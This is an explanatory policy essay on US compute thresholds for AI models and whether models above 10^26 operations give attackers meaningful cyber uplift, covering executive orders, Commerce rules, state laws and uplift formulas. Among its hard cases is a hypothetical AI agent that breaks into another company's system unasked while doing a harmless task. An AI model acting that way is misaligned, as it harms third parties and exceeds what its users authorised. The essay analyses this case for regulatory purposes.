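# Do AI models above the US compute threshold give meaningful help to malicious cyber operations?

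## Where the 10^26 threshold came from and where it applies now

Some United States rules on artificial intelligence (AI) single out models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. President Joe Biden introduced this compute threshold in an executive order in October 2023. For just under fifteen months, one clause of the order treated models above the threshold as potentially useful to people who break into or damage computer systems, if the developers trained them on a large enough cluster of computers. That clause is no longer in force, but the threshold remains in state laws and in a federal export rule that nobody enforces. The rules only presumed an answer to whether models above the threshold give attackers meaningful help, which depends on the models themselves.

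### Operations, training and attacks

The AI models discussed here are very large mathematical functions that take in text, images or code and produce text or code. Their output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication. Engineers often write FLOP, short for floating-point operation, after the format computers use for numbers with a fractional part. US rules also count operations on whole numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is easily confused with computing speed, because the industry rates chips in operations per second. Slow machines can also reach 10^26 operations if they run for long enough.

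Training mostly happens in two stages. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a very large collection, and software adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. During reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader can be a person, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. Developers use this second stage to turn a text predictor into a model that follows instructions and carries out long tasks.

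Inference is running a trained model on a task, and inference compute is the number of operations the run takes. The 10^26 threshold covers only training compute, so someone could run a model below the threshold against a single target for a year and the model would be no closer to the threshold.

Training on this scale needs thousands of specialised chips, connected in a cluster so that they all work on one model. A developer can buy the cluster or rent it from a cloud infrastructure provider. US regulations call what these providers sell "infrastructure as a service". Customers get processing, storage and networks on which they can run software they choose, while the provider keeps control of most of the hardware.

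A vulnerability is a flaw in software that weakens its security, and an exploit is a working method of taking advantage of that flaw. Defenders also look for vulnerabilities to fix them, so a model that finds them well is useful to both attackers and defenders.

### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, contained what *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) calls the first "living example" of a compute threshold. Such a threshold is appealing largely because a developer can estimate an operation count before training starts, whereas a test of capability needs a finished model. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists several other measures, including benchmark scores, revenue and number of users, but most of them become available only once the model exists.

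Section 4.2 of the order applied the 10^26 threshold separately to two groups (Federal Register, 2023).

Under sections 4.2(a) and 4.2(b), companies developing a potential "dual-use foundation model" had to tell the government their training plans, who held the weights and how they were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers play the adversary. The order defined such a model largely by what it can do. The model had to be large and general, and it had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. One of the order's three examples of such tasks was "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation".

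Nobody can tell from a training plan whether a model will have that property. So in section 4.2(b) of his executive order, Biden told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting, and he set interim ones until it did. Under those, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone with a large enough computing cluster also had to report it, even if they had not trained anything on it.

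Section 4.2(c) concerned foreign customers of US clouds. It rested on a different legal footing, the national emergency over malicious hacking that President Barack Obama had declared in April 2015. Biden instructed Commerce to propose regulations under which US cloud providers would report each foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Commerce's response was the proposed cloud rule of January 2024. The department also had to work out which technical conditions gave a model those capabilities. Until it did so, a model counted as having them if it met all of these conditions:

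- it needs more than 10^26 operations, whether on whole numbers or on floating-point ones;
- its training takes place on a cluster whose machines all sit in a single datacenter;
- networking of over 100 gigabits per second connects those machines;
- the cluster has a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

This is narrower than the test for developers, where the operation count was enough by itself. A cluster of the stated size, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. In practice it would take longer, because no cluster sustains that speed. A cluster a tenth as fast could do the same training in about four months at full speed, but on a literal reading the clause would not have covered its customer, or a customer who split the work between two sites.

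A larger gap comes from the clause's design, not from loose drafting. It covered people who train models. An attacker who pays for access to someone else's finished model, or downloads one, would not have triggered a report, because they train nothing on this scale.

### Why 10^26

Section 4.2 gives no reason for the number. Later documents explain why officials wanted reports, but not why reporting should start at 10^26. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a cloud rule proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, is typical. It describes foreign attackers who rent US servers, use them for theft and espionage, and quickly move to replacement machines. It also raises the concern that they might rent enough computing power to train models that "assist or automate" their attacks. This is a decent argument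 for identifying customers, but it would support a threshold of 10^25 equally well.

The closest thing to an explanation of the 10^26 threshold is a remark in Commerce's September 2024 proposal on developers' reports that it "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use" (Federal Register, 2024). Commerce cited a count of large models published that April by Epoch, a group that tracks AI development. It made the remark to argue that the rule would not burden small businesses, because only wealthy technology companies could approach the threshold. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its model and cluster thresholds.

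If virtually no model in use had crossed the threshold by September 2024, probably none had in October 2023. Officials therefore set it above the models that existed, and had none, or almost none, from which to observe how much models above it helped attackers. They may have extrapolated from smaller models, but if so they did not publish their reasoning. They also used the same figure in 4.2(b) for a range of dangers, including chemical and nuclear weapons and models that evade human control, and in 4.2(c) for hacking alone. The figure therefore looks more like a marker for the next generation of models than an estimate of how much training a model needs to be capable of hacking.

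The European Union set its threshold at 10^25, a tenth of the US figure, in the AI Act that it adopted in June 2024. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024), by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, says that a developer that crosses either threshold is "going to spend a lot of time dealing with government agencies". The European threshold was not specific to hacking either. The tenfold difference between two governments looking at the same industry is a reason not to read much precision into either number.

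### What Commerce did with the number

Commerce first gathered information under the order through a mandatory survey, which it sent on January 26, 2024 to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models.

Three days later it published the proposed cloud rule, which had two parts. The first would require US cloud providers to run a customer identification programme. They would collect names, addresses, payment details, contact details and internet addresses, verify the identity of foreign customers, and make their foreign resellers do the same. If the customer was a company, the programme would also cover any individual who owned or controlled at least 25 percent of it. The second part would require a provider to report to Commerce when it knew, or was aware of a high probability, that a transaction could allow a foreign person to train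 an AI model of the kind described in 4.2(c).

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, gives the draft definition of such a model. It would cover any model that met technical conditions Commerce would publish later, and it did not contain 10^26. Bureau of Industry and Security officials mentioned one possible condition, a set amount of compute for *pre-training*, which would not have counted reinforcement learning. Commerce does not appear to have ever published the conditions, so the only figure the phrase ever had came from the interim clause in Biden's order.

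When Commerce first asked for comments on the identification scheme in 2021, some respondents predicted that capable attackers would get around any identity check, and most expected compliance costs to be substantial.

The September 2024 proposal covered the other half of section 4.2, the developers' reports, and did include the 10^26 threshold. Any US company or person who carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months, would have to notify Commerce every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. Commerce also proposed dropping the single-datacenter condition for clusters and raising the networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. A multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step of the arithmetic used in training, would count as two operations. The proposal defined training as any process by which a model learns from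 data using computing power, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, so a developer could not stay below the threshold by leaving that second stage out of its total.

The third use came on January 15, 2025, in the last week of Biden's term, when Commerce published an interim final rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model weights. The weight restrictions covered closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, trained with more than 10^26 operations. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) describes the threshold as adjustable. Hacking was among the official reasons for the rule. The preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cites an assessment by the Director of National Intelligence that AI models could "support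 powerful offensive cyber operations", alongside weapons of mass destruction, military uses and mass surveillance.

This rule also had the same target as the proposed cloud rule, but used export controls. If a Chinese company trains a model on rented machines in the US, sending the finished weights to the company is an export. According to National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster*, the rule presumed that certain cloud services would lead to unauthorised exports of this kind, which in effect barred providers from selling those services to customers in China. This was much stricter than requiring providers to report to Commerce, as the proposed cloud rule would have done.

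### Revocation, and what it left behind

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, including its interim clause, on January 20, 2025, through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to the statutory notes at Counsel Stack. Another order that month, published in the Federal Register (2025), directed officials to review all agency actions under the revoked order. However, revoking an order does not by itself repeal regulations, and the three Commerce documents did not all have the same outcome.

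Commerce gave up on the export rule without repealing it. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined that announcement. In GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the office concluded that the export rule "remains legally in effect" until Commerce finishes a formal rescission. (AGORA lists the rule as defunct, which is right about practice and wrong about law.)

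To complete the rescission, Commerce sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). By mid-2026 the bureau was aiming to finish by the end of September, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). A copy of the export regulations at CustomsMobile, last checked for updates on August 26, still referred to the control on model weights.

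In September 2025, eight months after the revocation, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) summarised an agenda in which Commerce still planned to make the proposal on developers' reports a final rule. The proposal is not in the selection of 2026 agenda items in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*.

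Commerce probably never finalised the proposed cloud rule and has stopped working on it, though agencies seldom announce such decisions. Comments closed on April 29, 2024, and the copy that AGORA collected in March 2025 was still a proposal. The rule is absent from the agenda highlights of September 2025, which do include an item on cloud computing, but under a separate programme on technology supply chains. The 2026 selection doesn't list it either, whether as pending, long-term, completed or withdrawn. Both lists are partial, so this doesn't prove a formal withdrawal. The AI reports lost their basis when Trump revoked the 2023 order, but the identity checks rest on an order that he signed on January 19, 2021, so Commerce could revive those without any reference to 10^26.

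Federal policy on AI and hacking has since moved to Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which sets up a voluntary framework that relies on benchmarks (Center for Cybersecurity Policy, *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy*).

### The state laws

The threshold now also appears in state law. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which included a compute threshold, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Large developers of these models must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employee whistleblowers.

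New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same figure and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). According to the text on the New York State Senate site, the legislature wants developers to take care in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks". Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

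Under section 4.2(c), a model above the threshold legally counted as a potential hacking tool. The state laws instead use the threshold to determine which developers must publish, report and, in Illinois, submit to audits. Those developers must then assess for themselves what their models can do. As of early December 2026, only the California law is in force. Large developers above the threshold will owe duties to New York and Illinois from January. In practice, exceeding the threshold does not by itself create any duty to a federal agency.

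## What "malicious cyber-enabled activity" covers

US officials had used the phrase "malicious cyber-enabled activity" for eight years before Biden's 2023 order applied it to AI models. It comes from sanctions law, where officials can look at evidence of an attack to decide whether a particular person was responsible. When a cloud customer is about to train a model, there is no attack to examine, so officials have to guess what somebody might do with the model later. In its proposed cloud rule, Commerce tried to define models that could be used for this activity. Read literally, its definition could cover most large language models, and Commerce left the actual criteria to a later document.

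### Sanctions against hackers

Executive Order 13694, which Obama signed on April 1, 2015, let the Treasury freeze the US property of people behind serious cyberattacks from abroad. The order uses the phrase "malicious cyber-enabled activities" in its title and in its declaration of a national emergency. Section 6, as published in the Federal Register, defines five terms, including "person" and "misappropriation", but not this phrase. The regulations the Treasury issued that December did not define "cyber-enabled activities" either, according to National Law Review.

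The order did not need a definition because section 1 set out whom the Treasury could sanction. The person had to be responsible for, complicit in or engaged in cyber-enabled activities from outside the United States. Those activities had to be reasonably likely to cause, or have materially contributed to, a "significant threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, and they had to have the "purpose or effect" of causing at least one listed harm. The original four harms were damage to computers that support critical infrastructure, disruption of the infrastructure's services, significant disruption of any computer or network, and significant theft of money, trade secrets or personal data for gain.

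In December 2016 Obama added elections to the list. The Federal Register's *Cyber-Related Sanctions Regulations* (2022) reproduces the new clause, which covers tampering with, altering or misappropriating information with the purpose or effect of interfering with an election. Stealing a party's emails to influence a vote is covered. Disinformation alone is not, because inventing a story about a candidate doesn't involve tampering with or taking anyone's information.

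The Office of Foreign Assets Control, the part of the Treasury that runs sanctions, gave examples of malicious cyber-enabled activities in its guidance (OFAC, 2016). They include "deliberate activities" that involve unauthorised access to a computer system, getting around protections such as a firewall, or compromising hardware or software in the supply chain. OFAC did not intend the sanctions for researchers acting in good faith, people whose computers an attacker has taken over without their knowledge, or penetration testers, whom companies hire to test their systems by attacking them.

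"Cyber-enabled" excludes little by itself. The Treasury's current regulations, in a copy at CustomsMobile, apply it to any act "primarily accomplished through or facilitated by computers or other electronic devices", which includes sending an email. The definition therefore relies on the word "malicious" and the list of harms to distinguish attacks from ordinary computer use.

### The 2021 definition

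Trump's Executive Order 13984 of January 19, 2021 reused the phrase for a different problem: attackers who rent US servers and move on before investigators can trace them. This order, which the Bureau of Industry and Security later had to turn into regulations, does define the phrase, in section 5(f). The definition is a single sentence with these parts:

- **"Activities".** There is no minimum amount of harm.
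- **"Other than those authorized by or in accordance with United States law".** This leaves out the penetration tester with a contract and the US intelligence officer acting lawfully. It does not leave out a foreign intelligence officer whose own government approved the operation.
- **"That seek to compromise or impair".** A failed attempt counts. An accident doesn't, because nobody sought it.
- **"The confidentiality, integrity, or availability".** These are the three standard goals of computer security. Commerce later defined them, roughly, as keeping information to those allowed to see it, guarding it against improper change or destruction, and making sure that authorised people can reach it reliably. Theft breaches confidentiality, tampering breaches integrity, and flooding a server with traffic breaches availability.
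- **The targets.** These are computer, information and communications systems, networks, "physical or virtual infrastructure controlled by computers", and any information stored on them. The valves of a water plant are covered, as well as its customer database.

This definition is wider than the one in the 2015 sanctions order because it drops the "significant threat" requirement, so a petty break-in counts. But it is also narrower, because the activity has to aim at the harm, whereas a harmful *effect* was enough under the order.

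The definition suits its original purpose quite well. Section 2 of the 2021 order let Commerce restrict cloud accounts if it found reasonable grounds to conclude that a foreign person had "established a pattern of conduct" of using US cloud products for such activities, or that a country had a significant number of people doing so. Officials had to consider evidence that attackers had obtained the products in that country, and how much the person's products were also used for legitimate business. These tests all concern what people have done. The sanctions order also covers attempts, and acts "reasonably likely" to cause a threat, but the official still starts from a particular person's act and forecasts its consequences.

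Biden kept to this approach when he revised the sanctions criteria on January 16, 2025, in *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). He dropped "significant" from the four original harms, replaced "purpose or effect" with "purpose of or involve", and added ransomware and attempts to gain unauthorised access. The criteria still apply to persons and their conduct and do not mention AI models, although Biden had by then been applying the phrase "malicious cyber-enabled activity" to models for more than a year.

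### From acts to models

Section 4.2(c) of the 2023 order concerned models with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". The 2021 definition distinguishes attacks from other activities mainly by permission and aim, neither of which can be determined from a model's training plan. For example, using a working exploit produced by a model is a lawful test if the system's owner has agreed, but using the same exploit from the same model without the owner's agreement is probably a crime.

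Without the elements of permission and aim, the phrase means little more than "something to do with compromising computers". The words "potential" and "could" weaken it further. The earlier sanctions order also covered people who helped attackers, but only if they had "materially assisted" an activity or supplied goods, services or support for it. The 2023 phrase requires neither material help nor an attack.

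It can still be reasonable to regulate a product by what people might do with it, as export controls have done for decades with machine tools, chemicals and chips. But those controls generally use technical specifications, so that an exporter can check a product against a list. Section 4.2(c) needed something similar, so Biden told Commerce to work out the technical conditions.

### The definition in the proposed cloud rule

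In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a definition of the type of "large AI model" covered by section 4.2(c). For "malicious cyber-enabled activity", it reused the 2021 definition almost word for word.

The model must have "the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model" or otherwise have "technical parameters of concern". The definition of a dual-use foundation model sets a minimum size of tens of billions of parameters, but "technical conditions" presumably meant the reporting conditions that Commerce had yet to set for such models. The alternative, "technical parameters of concern", specifies nothing. It isn't clear whether "parameters" means a model's adjustable numbers or its characteristics in general. BSA (2024), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, called the expression imprecise in its comments to Commerce and added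 that Commerce had not shown the number of parameters to be the right measure of risk. The category's name also includes the word "large", which the definition never explains.

The model must also be able to do something that "could be used to aid or automate aspects of" such activity. Each part of this lowers the bar:

- "Could be used" asks only whether a use is possible. It does not ask how likely the use is, who would be capable of it, or whether the attacker could manage as well without the model.
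- "Aid" is much weaker than "automate". A model that automates an attack replaces some of the attacker's work, whereas one that aids it might only tidy up a script.
- "Aspects" means that any stage will do. An attack involves research, writing, programming and bookkeeping, and the wording doesn't require help with the hard stages.

A list of seven examples follows, introduced by "including but not limited to", so a model with none of the listed capabilities might still count. Three of the examples easily fit the 2021 definition: denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops responding; data poisoning, which corrupts the data that another AI model learns from; and remote command-and-control, by which an attacker directs machines already under their control. Social engineering, or tricking people into giving up access or information, usually fits too. Vulnerability discovery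 and the choice of targets are preparation for an attack, and defenders also look for vulnerabilities every day.

The odd entry is "disinformation or misinformation generation and/or propagation". A false news story does not impair the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system. "Misinformation" also commonly means falsehoods spread by mistake, which does not fit easily with a definition that requires activities to "seek" a harm. On a narrower reading, the entries count only as parts of an attack on a system, such as a false announcement that lures people to a fake login page. This reading makes the rule more coherent, and a court might well prefer it, but a cloud provider deciding whether to report a customer could not be sure of it.

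### Five hard cases

Suppose that each of the following systems runs on a model large enough to satisfy the part of the definition about technical conditions.

A coding assistant writes and corrects programs on request. Its ordinary users do nothing that the 2021 definition covers, but an attacker could ask it for part of a malicious program. The proposed cloud rule would therefore count it, because it has a capability that could aid an aspect of an attack. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), two analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reached the same conclusion in their comment to Commerce. They judged that any model that can generate computer code is "potentially capable" of malicious cyber activity, and that most of the latest language models could already generate code in April 2024.

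A phishing email tricks its reader into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. Sending one is clearly malicious cyber-enabled activity, because the sender seeks to breach confidentiality. The proposed cloud rule would also count the model that wrote the email, under social engineering. But the model needs only the ability to write a persuasive email in somebody else's style, which a marketing department also wants from a chatbot. The rule's wording therefore identifies a real misuse but doesn't distinguish worrying models from normal ones.

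The defender's bug finder is the most awkward case for the rule. A company runs a model over its own software, finds vulnerabilities and fixes them. The owner has given permission and nobody seeks to impair anything, so the activity is outside the 2021 definition, and OFAC's guidance on sanctions expressly supports such work. The model is inside the proposed definition, because vulnerability discovery is on the list. In the 2021 order, legitimate use was something officials had to weigh before they restricted a foreign person's cloud accounts. The model definition has no counterpart to this, so a foreign security company that trained a purely defensive model could have found itself in Commerce's files. (Reporting a training run is not the same as banning it, which makes the mistake less costly.)

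The mismatch is reversed for a disinformation generator, because the rule names the capability but producing disinformation is not an attack on a computer. Even the 2016 election clause applies only when someone tampers with or takes information. It would have been reasonable for officials to want reports on models that could mass-produce political falsehoods, but an emergency power aimed at hacking was a strange way to require them.

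The last case involves an AI agent, which is a model connected to software tools so that it can take many steps without a person approving each one. Suppose a user gives an agent a harmless task, and the agent breaks into another company's system to get something it needs. In the 2021 definition, the subject of "seek" is the activities, so a lawyer could argue that a break-in counts even if no human wanted it. But the consequences fall on a "person", defined in the orders as an individual or an organisation, and an agent is neither. The user is a person, but OFAC's word "deliberate" doesn't fit someone who assigned a harmless task. The older "purpose or effect" test fits better, because a company that ran the agent might be responsible for an activity with a harmful effect. The activity would still have to amount to a significant threat.

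The proposed cloud rule would cover the agent's model indirectly. The words "used in" imply a human user, but a model that can break into a system unasked can presumably do so for an attacker too, so it has the capability the rule covers. Judging models by capability instead of intent is an advantage, at least in this case.

### Breadth, vagueness and delay

Commerce received 522 comments on the proposed cloud rule, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Some respondents offered their own definitions of a large AI model, and others wanted Commerce to abandon the disclosure requirements. Their objections to the definition concern different faults, each with its own remedy.

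One fault of the definition is its breadth. A coding assistant can fairly clearly aid an aspect of an attack, but so can nearly every capable model. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned that the definition could include any sufficiently large model unless technical parameters narrowed it. Commerce would have had to raise the bar, for example by requiring a model to do something difficult, because clearer drafting would not fix this. Feldgoise and Dohmen asked for guidance on "potentially capable" because of this breadth.

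The wording is also vague in places, most plainly in "technical parameters of concern", so even a careful reader cannot tell whether some models are covered. This uncertainty matters more because the penalties are severe. BSA pointed out that violations could bring fines of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. A provider would have had 15 days to report once it knew of a covered transaction. BSA also objected that cloud providers usually cannot see what their customers are training, often because their contracts forbid them to look, so they could hardly judge whether a model might help with social engineering. BSA's members had an obvious interest in a rule that was cheap to obey, but the wording supports the complaint.

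Some of the uncertainty would have remained even with perfect access. Feldgoise and Dohmen observed that a model may go through several training runs, each above a compute threshold, and show worrying capabilities only after the last. Sometimes developers discover a capability only through extensive red-team testing or after release. Commerce recognized this problem in one of the rule's worked examples, in which a US company agrees to train a model for a foreign customer and the model does not at first meet the conditions. The deal becomes reportable when changes in training or "new insights about the model's capabilities" give the company reason to think it will. That company might well notice because it does the training itself, but a provider that only rents out machines probably would not.

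The remaining fault is that Commerce put off deciding what the definition meant. Under the proposed text, a model "shall be considered" covered if it meets technical conditions that Commerce would set in later rules. All four worked examples depend on those conditions or on equally undefined ones, and none shows how to decide whether a model meets them. The text also uses "if" rather than "only if", so a model might be covered without meeting the conditions. BSA objected that Commerce could set the conditions without any clear standard based on risk and then keep changing them.

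Both comments recommended a compute threshold. BSA suggested 10^26 operations. Feldgoise and Dohmen wanted Commerce to choose a figure and keep adjusting it, since a low one would flag more models than officials could review and a high one would miss smaller models with worrying capabilities. Feldgoise and Dohmen also questioned why the rule covered training and not deployment. A numerical threshold would have made the rule less vague, because a provider can estimate computing operations much more easily than intentions. It would have narrowed the rule only by excluding smaller models, and would still have covered larger models that were poor at hacking. BSA itself called its proposal potentially both overinclusive and underinclusive. It defended the threshold as objective and argued that training compute has some connection with performance, which is fair but is little evidence of hacking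 ability in particular.

### The conditions that Commerce promised

Commerce had a good answer to the charge that the definition was vague. The definition set only the outer boundary, and the department would publish the technical conditions in the Federal Register as a "binding interpretation" and update them as technology changed. Providers would then check a customer's plans against a list, as exporters do, and would not have to work out what "aspects" meant. Laws often put general terms in the main text and figures in a document that officials can revise quickly.

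This reply is weaker against the other complaints. Commerce planned to use interpretive rules, which explain what an existing regulation means. Agencies can issue these without asking for public comment, and US courts do not ordinarily treat them as having the force of law, so "binding" overstated their force. More importantly, the broad definition would hardly have limited the choice of conditions. Nearly all capable models could aid some aspect of an attack, so nearly any condition would pick out models that fit the definition.

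The reports would have revealed little about whether a model could help with hacking. A provider's first report would have identified the customer, estimated the number of computing operations, given the expected start and end dates, and described the chips and the security of the model weights. It would not have had to include any test of what the model could do in an attack, although Commerce could have asked follow-up questions.

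Commerce almost certainly never published the conditions. The cloud rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked the order that called for them, so an interpretive rule would have had no final regulation to interpret. In April 2024, Akin Gump reasonably expected a final rule with new obligations, but that forecast was wrong.

When Commerce returned to rented computing power in November 2026, it avoided the phrase's main difficulty, which is predicting whether a model will be useful to hackers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as a way to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get round chip export controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in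 data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. A data centre can apply this test by finding out who its customer is and how much computing the customer gets. The rule does not sort models by how useful they would be to hackers.

### Narrower wordings

The proposed cloud rule also contained a better definition, most of which an evaluator can test. It copied the 2023 order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, including its example about "powerful offensive cyber operations" against "a wide range" of possible targets. Under this definition, the model has to help with the hard part of an attack by both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, with some automation and against more than one kind of system.

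This wording excludes the phishing writer, the disinformation generator, and a coding assistant with no particular skill at exploits. It would cover the agent if its break-in reflected a general ability. Because of the word "and", it covers the defender's bug finder only if the model also builds exploits to prove the flaws it finds, whoever owns it. That seems right for a rule about capability, since a thief could use the same model. The definition also covers models that "could be easily modified" to perform well, even if they have safeguards against misuse.

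The order's wording is much narrower than Commerce's in the cloud rule, but it is still vague. "Powerful", "wide range", "high levels of performance" and "serious risk" are all matters of degree, and the order gave no scale for any of them. The words "such as by" before the examples also mean that a model could qualify by posing some other serious risk to security. A published test with a pass mark could have made the wording workable.

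California's SB 53, by contrast, uses 10^26 operations to decide which models are covered, and separately defines the catastrophic risks that their large developers must deal with. One of these is that a frontier model carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. The risk counts only if a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage or loss. The vague words in this definition therefore affect what a developer has to assess, but not who has to obey the law.

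The SB 53 clause and the sanctions phrase cover nearly opposite cases. The clause covers the agent that breaks in without being told to, provided the possible harm is large enough. A criminal who steers a model through an attack step by step falls outside the clause because a human is supervising, though this is the case for which Obama and Trump used "malicious cyber-enabled activity". A criminal who starts an agent and leaves it unsupervised is an intermediate case, probably inside the clause.

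| System | Proposed cloud rule | Cyber example in the dual-use foundation model definition | SB 53's clause on unsupervised cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | Yes, if it can write code useful in an attack | Only if it is also good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | No, while a person directs it |
| Phishing-email writer | Yes, as social engineering | No | No, while a person runs the campaign |
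| Defender's bug finder | Yes, as vulnerability discovery | Yes, if it can also exploit flaws in a wide range of systems | No, while defenders supervise it |
| Disinformation generator | Yes on a literal reading, no if it must be part of an attack on a system | No | No |
| Agent that breaks in unasked | Yes, because it has the capability | Yes, if it could do the same to many kinds of target | Yes, if the possible harm is catastrophic |

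All three wordings omit a comparison with what an attacker could do otherwise. A Senate bill of December 2024, which never became law, included one. Under the text in AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), the bill covered models above 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or designed for outputs in certain fields, including "cyber capabilities". Before releasing such a model, anyone would have had to run an evaluation designed by officials and send them the results. The evaluation would have compared the model's risk with a baseline, also set by officials, of a person's ability to create a cyber threat without access to any covered model. A coding assistant above the threshold would have been covered, but it would have added nothing to the baseline if an attacker could do just as well with a search engine and a smaller model.

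## What counts as meaningful uplift

The Senate bill's comparison is a version of what AI researchers call uplift, the difference between what an attacker can achieve with a model and without it. The size of that difference depends heavily on what "without" means, and companies, officials and researchers have defined it differently.

### Total and marginal uplift

Take an attacker *a*, a task *t* and a model *m*, and let P(a, t, m) be the probability that the attacker succeeds at the task using the model. Uplift is then:

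U(a, t, m) = P(a, t, m) − P(a, t, no model)

Marginal uplift uses a harder comparison:

M(a, t, m) = P(a, t, m) − P(a, t, best alternative)

The best alternative is the other option that would give this attacker the highest chance of success. It might be free hacking software, a hired specialist or another AI model. Working without a model is always one of the alternatives, so marginal uplift cannot be larger than total uplift.

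In a hypothetical case, an attacker succeeds 5% of the time with no model, 30% with the best model below the compute threshold and 35% with a model above it. The larger model's total uplift is 30 percentage points, but the smaller model already provides 25 of those, so the larger model's marginal uplift is 5 points. A rule that applies only above 10^26 operations can affect only those 5 points. Even if the rule kept every attacker from using the larger model, they would still succeed 30% of the time as long as the smaller one stayed available.

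When success is rare, a large increase can look small in percentage points. If the success rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, the gain is less than one point, but the same number of attempts produces ten times as many successful attacks. That matters a great deal if each successful attack shuts down a hospital.

Both formulas also ignore cost. Suppose the attacker has $10,000 to spend and plenty of similar targets (these numbers are invented too):

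| Case | Success per attempt | Cost per attempt | Attempts | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 5% | $500 | 20 | 1 |
| Best model below the threshold | 30% | $100 | 100 | 30 |
| Model above it, same price | 35% | $100 | 100 | 35 |
| Model above it, no better but cheaper | 30% | $20 | 500 | 150 |
| Model above it, better but more expensive | 35% | $500 | 20 | 7 |

The cheaper model has no marginal uplift under the formula, yet it produces five times as many victims as the model below the threshold. The expensive model would be a poor choice for mass attacks, but an attacker with a single valuable target might still pay for it, especially if a failed attempt would alert the defenders.

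### Novices, criminal groups and states

The formulas include the attacker because the same model can be worth a lot to one person and almost nothing to another.

Novices have the most room to improve. Security professionals call unskilled attackers who run other people's code "script kiddies." These attackers get stuck when no ready-made code fits the target, and a model that writes the code removes that obstacle. However, novices are also the least likely to notice when the model is wrong.

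Criminal groups can already carry out ordinary attacks, and they can buy tools or hire people for the parts they cannot do. Labour limits them more than skill does, because somebody has to research each victim and work through each network. A model may therefore help them mostly by lowering the cost of each attempt.

States employ specialists who can spend months on one target. Their success rate against ordinary targets is probably high already, so a model can add little to it. A model could help more by assisting with the hardest work, such as finding unknown vulnerabilities in well-defended systems, or by freeing specialists for other operations. States also have better alternatives because they can adapt models for themselves. *Public Safety*, part of a review of open-weight models by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), notes that fine-tuning would especially suit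 attackers who operate often enough to have collected good training data.

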